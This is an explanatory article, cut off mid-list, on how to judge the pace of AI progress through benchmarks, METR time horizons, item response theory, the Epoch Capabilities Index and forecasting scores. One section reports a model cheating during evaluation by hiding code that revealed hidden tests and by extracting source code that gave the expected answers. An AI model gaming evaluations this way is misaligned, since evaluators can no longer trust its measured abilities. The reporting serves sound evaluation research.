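# How to assess the pace of AI capability progress and weigh expert opinion against public commentary

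## Background: three questions about AI progress and the terms they need

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A company first trains a model to predict the next word in a large body of human writing, then trains it further to answer questions, write software and carry out longer jobs on a computer. New versions appear every few months. People who follow the models closely disagree about how fast they are improving, and investors and governments have plans that depend on the answer.

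The disagreement was unusually plain in November 2026. On 5 November, METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On 20 November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

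Other writers announced the end of the boom in the same weeks. The pseudonymous blogger Ephektikoi (2026) called the technology a dead end in *Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence*. A panel of 12 experts convened by Stanford University concluded that building models with ever more computing power and data is running into limits, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Stanford AI100 report*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) on 13 November and *Game over, man* (2026) three days later. The technology critic Ed Zitron had already published *AI Is Slowing Down* (2026) in June.

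An outsider who wants to know who is right about AI progress has three questions to answer. What do the measurements show? Which experts are credible, given that some work for AI companies and others sell newsletters? And does it mean anything when thousands of people online say that the models have stalled or got worse?

### Benchmarks and saturation

Most measurements of AI start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Because the tasks stay the same, researchers can give them to two models released a year apart and compare the scores.

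Benchmark scores have a ceiling. Once the best models come close to it, the benchmark no longer separates them, and researchers call it saturated. Tests that their makers expected to last for years now saturate in months. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions designed to be hard for AI, the leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the best result rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025.

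Saturation can easily be mistaken for stagnation, because percentage scores must level off near 100% whether or not models are still improving. Suppose that one model scores 60%, its successor 80%, and the next two 97% and 98%. The last two models may be almost equal, or the newer one may be far better but have had hardly any questions left on which to show it. Some of the remaining questions may also be broken. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in all nine of the widely used benchmarks it covered.

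So researchers write a harder test, but its scores are not comparable with scores on the old one. The newsletter Second Thoughts, in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, gives the example of someone looking at speech recognition results in 2013. That person might have guessed the speech scores for 2015, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016. Short, unconnected curves do not form a long trend. The two main solutions researchers have tried are ranking all tasks by how long they take a human expert and statistically combining many overlapping benchmarks into one score.

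Neither repair removes the more basic limitation that benchmarks mostly contain work that is easy to score. Second Thoughts points out that by 2018 language models were beating people on one reading-comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

### What has driven the gains

For most of the past five years, AI progress came mainly from scaling, which means using more computing power and more text in training. Better methods also helped, since an improved training procedure produces a more capable model on the same hardware.

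Reinforcement learning also drives progress. Developers give a model problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code that must run. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training adjusts it to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a version of this method for its R1 model in January 2025. It scored groups of outputs against preset rules and compared them with one another, so people did not need to label examples. This kind of training produced reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer.

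Reasoning models seem to have sped up AI progress as well as raised scores. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the four measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line began higher and rose two to three times as steeply. Epoch AI is cautious about the cause, because companies began using more computing power on each answer at around the same time.

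The fourth measure is an exception. It comes from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools, and a single straight line fitted its results best. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning is therefore easy to apply. Gains may well be slower in other areas. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that calls for judgment, and its researchers thought none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

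The Stanford panel's warning concerns one driver of progress, scaling, which is short of new high-quality data and increasingly expensive. Constantin reports that the panel expects the next phase to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. A shortage of data would slow progress only if the other drivers failed to make up for it.

### Level, pace, acceleration and effects

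In much of the November quarrel, people are talking about different things. The level of capability is what models can do at a given date. Pace is how fast that level rises, and acceleration is an increase in pace. Effects are the resulting changes in the world, such as changes in jobs, profits and share prices.

If the best score on a test goes from 20 to 30 to 40 in successive years, the level is 40, the pace is 10 points a year and there is no acceleration. A jump to 55 the next year would be acceleration. If the length of task a model can handle goes from one hour to two, four and eight in equal periods, the steps get bigger but the doubling time stays the same. Researchers usually count that as a steady pace, and Epoch AI takes the logarithm of such figures so that steady doubling becomes a straight line. "Exponential progress" therefore doesn't mean that progress is accelerating. The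 post *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes a move from roughly threefold to tenfold growth a year in one of METR's measures, which is acceleration because the growth rate itself rises.

It is easy to slide from one of these claims to another:

- **From level to pace.** AI agents failed about one attempt in three on structured benchmarks in 2025, which sounds like a technology that is stuck. But on one of those benchmarks, OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, Stanford HAI records a rise from roughly 12% to 66.3%. The level was mediocre and the pace was very high.
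- **From acceleration to pace.** Epoch AI saw no sign of acceleration on WeirdML V2. Someone who hears that as "no progress" has misheard, because scores there kept climbing at a constant rate.
- **From effects to pace.** In October the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo wrote that AI had brought no financial payoff to American companies outside the technology sector, as Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) relates. That could be entirely true while models improve faster than ever.
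- **From pace to effects.** The essayist Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, makes the opposite correction. Those who predicted very fast improvement were right, he argues, but it does not follow that they are right about the world being transformed, and he asks where the growth and the job losses are.

Marcus's two November posts are mostly about effects. In the first, he cites training costs, elusive profits and unreliable output, and concedes that the models may be improving, though perhaps not fast enough to justify the money. The second is about falling share prices. Nearly everything in both posts is compatible with METR's findings.

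In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their own companies to argue that, on real research tasks, the models are much less capable than the popular charts imply and are improving much more slowly. These claims about level and pace conflict directly with the evaluators' claims, and better measurement could settle the disagreement.

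Headlines can oversimplify forecasts in a similar way. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on the "clear possibility" of hitting a wall. Later in the article, Bengio calls this a minority scenario and thinks continued progress is more likely. Someone who read only the headline would get roughly the opposite of his view.

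AI's effects give some information about its capability, but not much. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd lists rising AI revenue as a possible sign of acceleration, but notes that the rise came from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI and might not last. Todd thinks benchmark results would give the clearest signal.

### The groups whose views are compared

Company insiders see the most because they use models that the public does not have and know what went into them. NDTV reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this point in a response to METR, saying that outsiders struggle to get a sense of the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the leading companies. Insiders also own shares, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when McCandlish wrote. Their evidence can still be candid. Anthropic's *When AI builds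 itself* reports that the company's engineers produce eight times as much code per day as they did before, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

Outside researchers at METR, Epoch AI and universities have less access and usually less at stake. They are not completely separate from the AI companies, however. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies for its work, but they give it access to models and let it use them for free.

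Superforecasters are people whose predictions scored as highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Few of them are AI specialists, so the case for considering their AI forecasts rests on their accuracy on other subjects.

The public expresses its views in surveys and in posted comments, which are easy to confuse. A pollster selects survey respondents, ideally at random, so that their answers resemble everyone else's, whereas people who post comments select themselves. Suppose that 1,000 people use a model and 100 of them think it has got worse. If one in five of the unhappy users posts about it, and one in a hundred of the others, there will be 20 complaints and 9 favourable posts. About 69% of the posts are then negative, although only 10% of the users are. The percentages would be the same with a million users, so having more users does not fix the problem.

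A proper sample would fix that, but people's standards also change. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can mark both as bad. They kept only votes on models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both bad" votes on the same pairs of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*. But better models were joining the site, and the overall share of "both bad" votes rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%. Expectations rose about as fast as quality, so anyone judging the pace of progress by users' satisfaction would have wrongly concluded that there was none.

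### Calibration and the Brier score

One way to compare such different groups is by their predictions, but this works only for predictions with a date and a threshold, unlike "Language models are a dead end." The post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives aususable example. Its median guess was that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that the task length would be below about 15 hours.

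The usual way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 10% chance scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, and someone who gave it 25% scores 0.56. Both thought the event unlikely, but the second forecast was closer to the outcome. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, which makes it a useful baseline.

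A single event proves little, because things with a 10% chance do happen. The picture can change over ten similar events:

| | Forecaster who says 10% | Forecaster who says 25% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score when an event happens | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Score when it does not | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Average if 1 event in 10 happens | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Average if 3 events in 10 happen | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The score also rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is q and a forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't affect the second term. The first is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction makes the score worse on average.

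Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. But calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score reflects this difference. That forecaster would average 0.21, while one who could tell the wet days from the dry ones would score close to zero.

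## Measuring pace by the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures every task by how long a human expert needs to finish it. These times range from seconds to days, so one chart can show both GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph in 2019, and the AI agents of 2026. The chart is probably the best-known evidence that AI is improving fast, and it is also the most debated.

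### From tasks to a time horizon

METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers pooled three sets of tasks because no existing set was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the newest models. As Second Thoughts describes them, the easiest are 66 single steps of software work that each take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest come from RE-Bench, where most experts can make progress on a problem given eight hours. The third set, HCAST, covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

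The first step is to measure how long each task takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which suits quantities that differ by multiples. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.

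Next, METR connects the model to a scaffold, a program that lets it use tools and see the results, and adjusts the set-up using a small group of practice tasks. It then runs the model six times on each of the main tasks, about 1,000 runs in all. Software scores the results, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to predict the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%. METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic axis against the model's release date.

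A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A series of short tasks doesn't count as a long one. METR treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide them up. A real multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem.

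A model's chance of success also varies between tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### A worked example of the curve

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR's first test of the model found a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two points are enough to recover the whole curve of success rate against task length.

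If t is the human time for a task and H is the 50% horizon, a logistic curve in the logarithm of t has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

where p is the predicted chance of success and k sets how steeply the curve falls. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are then (H/t)^k. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1. With H at 289 minutes and t at 27, H/t is 10.7, so 10.7^k must equal 4, which gives a k of about 0.58. The rest follows:

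| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 32 hours | 25% |

The curve is quite flat. Doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by only a third, so the model still has a fair chance on tasks far longer than its horizon and fails at many far shorter ones.

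The flat slope also makes the horizon very sensitive to small changes in the scores. Suppose Opus 4.5 had succeeded at 60% of tasks of around five hours instead of 50%, with the slope unchanged. Its odds of success at that length would be 1.5 to 1, and its horizon would double to more than nine and a half hours. METR's suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more at that time, so a ten-point change in the success rate on those tasks amounts to between one and two tasks. It isn't surprising, then, that METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 stretched from under two hours to 21 hours.

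### The results since 2025

The March 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR found that an exponential fitted the data through March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date. A curve that levels off also fitted poorly, because METR had seen no sign of slowing.

In January 2026, METR released a revised version that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR used it to re-estimate 14 models. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time was 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161), compared with 165 days on the original tasks.

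The yearly growth factor is 2 raised to the number of doublings in a year. A doubling time of seven months gives 12/7, or about 1.7, doublings a year and a growth factor of about 3.3. A doubling time of 131 days gives about 2.8 doublings a year and a growth factor of about 7.

| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to March 2025 | Original | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
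| From 2019 | Revised, with original estimates for models before 2023 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| From 2023 | Revised | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| From 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10 times |
| From 2024 | Revised | 89 days | 17 times |

The estimated growth rate depends more on the starting date than on the choice of tasks. Fits that start later show faster growth, as would be expected if progress had accelerated, and Epoch AI used this series in its test for acceleration. But the fits that start in 2024 are based on few models, and METR published no intervals for them. A range of 4.8 to 10.6 times a year, which corresponds to the interval around the 131-day doubling time, is a safer summary of the January data than 17 times a year.

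Fast growth may not last. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. The reasoning is presumably that companies can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total computing budget while it is a small share of that budget, but not once it is a large share.

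New models kept raising the record after the revision. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the main steps: about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimate of at least 16 hours (95% interval: 8.5 to 55 hours).

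### Why one point proves little

The Opus 4.6 result was twice the previous record, which GPT-5.2 had set only two months earlier, and many people took it as a sign of acceleration. METR's first estimate was even higher, at about 14.5 hours. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours without any new runs of the model or changes to the tasks.

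The correction was small compared with the remaining uncertainty. Lee points out that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes the METR researcher David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The upper end is so imprecise because a test can only bracket a model's ability if the model fails enough of the tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest. In May, METR began warning on its page that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with its current tasks.

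The shortage of long tasks is a serious problem. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January revision, and METR estimated the lengths of the other 26. The post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains why this is hard to fix. Timing two people on each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. By the time the work was finished, models might be able to complete those tasks too.

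Cheating makes task length even harder to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with its standard scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted source code that stated the expected answer.

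The horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule has some merit. A run in which a model cheats doesn't show whether it can do the task, so marking the run as a failure may understate the model's ability. Leaving these runs out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

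METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in capabilities. This is a reasonable way to assess one model, but an assessment that relies on the trend can't also be fresh evidence for it. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish the post, but says it changed no conclusions as a result.

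The title of Kinniment and colleagues' update, out by 20 November, ends "and are getting harder to measure". The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

### Errors in the human times

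Witkin's *Against the METR graph* is the harshest general criticism of the chart, and argues that it is hard to say what of substance anyone can learn from the benchmark. One of Witkin's complaints is that METR based its results on a very small, biased sample of people drawn from its own peers.

METR replies partly by describing the people it hires, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It also concedes that its testers start each task without knowing the project, like a new employee or a freelance contractor, whereas a professional doing similar work already knows it. METR therefore thinks its human times are probably too long. If someone familiar with the code would need 20 minutes for a task that METR records as an hour, a one-hour horizon overstates what the model can do for that person.

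Errors in the human task times greatly affect the estimated level of AI capability but have much less effect on the estimated pace. If every human time is three times too long, every horizon is three times too high, and correcting the error lowers the whole line on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. The doubling time changes only if the proportional error grows or shrinks with task length.

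ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some experts fail is harder than the successful times suggest.

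ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If so, the long tasks look shorter than they should, and true growth is faster than the chart shows, with a shorter doubling time. Nobody outside METR has the data to check this.

### Errors from the choice of tasks

The choice of tasks can change the slope of the trend, as the January revision shows. It lowered the horizons of two older models, both versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised those of the newer GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper.

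METR accepts that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks, and attributes this to having no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite an improvement and notes that the new doubling time falls within the old interval. But METR explains that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share 155 tasks, so their results should agree more closely than the interval suggests.

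The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A model whose time horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons have grown tenfold.

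On Lee's figures, this makes the recent speed-up harder to explain away, because the horizon grew faster where progress was harder. Between GPT-4 and o1, the leading models crossed most of the easy stretch, and the horizon doubled about every six months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, they were on the harder stretch, and it doubled about every three and a half months. Even if the true horizon for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time for that period is just under five months.

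### Is success half the time good enough?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to the alarm that followed the Mythos Preview result. Some commentators said Mythos had broken the graph because METR had no tasks left that were hard enough. Marcus answered that this was true only at a 50% success rate. At 80% or 95%, he argued, the existing tasks still left plenty of room for improvement, and unreliability has always been the main problem with these systems.

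The Opus 4.5 curve supports Marcus's point about the level of capability. The model's time horizon is nearly five hours at 50% success, but it reaches 95% only on tasks of about two minutes. The Decoder adds that its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models, so it did not set a record by that stricter standard.

METR has the stronger argument about pace. It finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates across its whole series of models, and expects the same at higher rates. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. The two-minute figure has the same weakness, since it comes from the far end of a curve fitted mostly to other tasks.

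### Tidy tasks and real work

Witkin calls METR's tasks contrived and unrealistic, drawing on a list that METR itself published. Software must be able to score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or judgment. No task involves working with or against other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few are set up so that a single mistake has serious consequences.

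METR doesn't dispute any of this. The original paper found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and later METR work found that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when software checked it. The November update tests judgment directly. In one new task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long questioned AI benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the move to more creative tests and found the result unsurprising.

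The concession still leaves the pace on messy work open. Models could be far behind there and catching up quickly, or far behind and stuck. Data from inside an AI company help, because they cover work that researchers actually needed done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents completed internal research tasks on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
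| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

Naam's case against the popular charts rests partly on these data. Naam estimates that, at 80% success, OpenAI's agents could handle internal tasks of about 12 minutes and Google's about 9. Extrapolating METR's chart to the best models of September 2026 gives 26.7 hours, 133 and 177 times as long. Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, not from METR measurements, and the figure is well beyond the point at which METR considers its tasks reliable. But the extrapolation can't explain all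 of such a large gap. In October, OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, many months after METR had measured horizons of 12 hours or more.

OpenAI's figures give less support to Naam's claim about the pace. In October, the odds of success were 0.85 on the shorter group of tasks and 0.54 on the longer group, whose tasks were roughly twice as long. Between March and October, the odds on the shorter tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.85. Based on how quickly the odds fell with task length in October, that improvement equals a little over two doublings of task length in seven months. Based on the steeper fall in March, it equals about one and a half. The doubling time is therefore between three and five months, close to METR's 131 days.

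Naam's comparison covers a shorter period, June to October, and uses the 80% level, where OpenAI's agents manage only very short tasks. The calculation from March also has problems, because it relies on two groups of tasks and on OpenAI's estimates of success, and researchers may have given the agents different kinds of work in October than in March. Still, the internal data show that agents can complete much shorter tasks than on the benchmark, but that the length is rising quickly, so the data don't show that progress on real tasks is slow.

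### Time horizons outside software

Marcus's other main objection is that the graph covers only software. A 16-hour horizon does not indicate whether a model could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

METR agrees that a horizon in software doesn't carry over to other work. When it estimated horizons in other domains, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model might manage days of work in one field and minutes in another. A single figure for "the length of task AI can do" therefore has no clear meaning without a specified field.

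Growth can also be much slower when models can't write out their reasoning before answering. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* applied the method under this restriction to 43 benchmarks from various domains. GPT-5.5 reached 50% on questions that take people about three minutes, and the horizon had doubled only about once a year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so the two series aren't strictly comparable. But the contrast between doubling yearly and doubling every four months suggests that much of the recent speed comes from models reasoning at length and using tools. Marcus similarly credits code interpreters and other added software for much of Mythos's advance.

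Which part of an AI agent improved makes no difference to someone delegating a job to it, but it matters for predictions, because gains from longer reasoning and better tools may not continue at the rate of the past two years.

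## Measuring pace by combining many benchmarks

METR's method requires timing people as they do tasks, which is expensive and has mostly confined it to software. Researchers have published far more results on ordinary benchmarks, which also cover science, mathematics, general knowledge and the use of images. But each benchmark is useful only for a short period.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, scored 5% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5, released the following June, scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a results page for the older model, shows that the best score is now 100%, so Tier 4 can't measure further improvement. FrontierMath can't separate very early models either. GPT-2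 was much better than the original GPT, but both would score zero.

### How item response theory joins benchmarks

Schools face a similar problem when they want to compare pupils who sat different exams. One solution is item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. The basic formula is

p = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

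Here p is the chance of success on a question, or the expected score on a whole benchmark. The model's ability is θ, the difficulty is b, and σ is the logistic function, the same S-shaped curve that METR fits. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A score climbs from 12% to 88% over four units of ability when a is 1, and over two units when a is 2.

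Suppose that two benchmarks both have a discrimination of 1, but one has a difficulty of 0 and the other a difficulty of 3:

| Ability of the model | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% |

The models improve steadily, by one unit of ability with each row. On the easy benchmark, their score gains shrink from 15 percentage points to 7 and then 3, so progress seems to be slowing. On the hard one, the gains grow from 15 points to 23, so progress seems to be accelerating.

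The formula also makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scored 73% on the easy benchmark, model C scored 50% on the hard one, and model B took both, scoring 88% and 27%. On the easy benchmark, A's score corresponds to an ability of 1 and B's to an ability of 2. B's 27% means the hard benchmark's difficulty is one unit above B's ability, at 3. C's 50% means its ability equals that difficulty, so C is also at 3, two units above A. Real scores never fit together this neatly, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that give the smallest total error.

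*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used this method to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, based on 1,324 scores. Google DeepMind paid for the work and employed two of the five authors. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so the researchers had to choose a zero, and they used the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

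The best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The scores were calculated without using release dates, so the method didn't assume the roughly straight line they form over time.

A single score can't show a model's particular strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's models tended to show the opposite pattern. The score works best as a summary of overall performance, and someone who needs a model for one kind of work should look at benchmarks for that work.

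### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only models with results on at least four benchmarks get a score. AI companies may report only their more flattering results, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards. The 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues found equals about 13 ECI points a year.

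In its first analysis of the trend, Epoch AI looked at models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the record scores, and the fit was best when the lines met in April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

The size and date of the change are uncertain because only 17 models had set records. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the break could have come at any time between March 2023 and August 2024. There is stronger evidence that some acceleration occurred. When Epoch AI randomly resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines fit the data better than one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily it penalised the extra complexity.

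In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the estimate and divided the models by type instead of by date. The record rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 among the others. The reasoning models have stayed close to their line:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Trend on that date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | None (sets the scale) | 150.1 |
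| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 | 154.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 | 158.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 162.0 |

Extending the line gave a predicted score of about 168 for a record-setting model in mid-November, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174. The best score on Epoch AI's site is now 173, so progress since the summer has been at the fast end of the predicted range.

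That comparison is slightly unfair, because adding new results changes old scores too. Opus 4.5 had 150 points in September and has 152 now. Epoch AI also switched to a new statistical model on 4 November, according to its *Our latest work*. Comparing current scores with one another is safer. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in November 2025, now has 153, so the record has risen by about 20 points in roughly a year. That may be the start of a faster trend, but a single model's score is often uncertain by around three points either way. Epoch AI (2026) still put the pace at 14 points a year in an overview updated on 5 November.

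### A forecasting test for acceleration

A flexible enough curve can fit any past data. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI therefore judged curves by how well they predicted data that wasn't used to fit them.

The four measures were ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. For each one, Epoch AI tried eight curves:

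- a single straight line
- separate lines for reasoning models and other models
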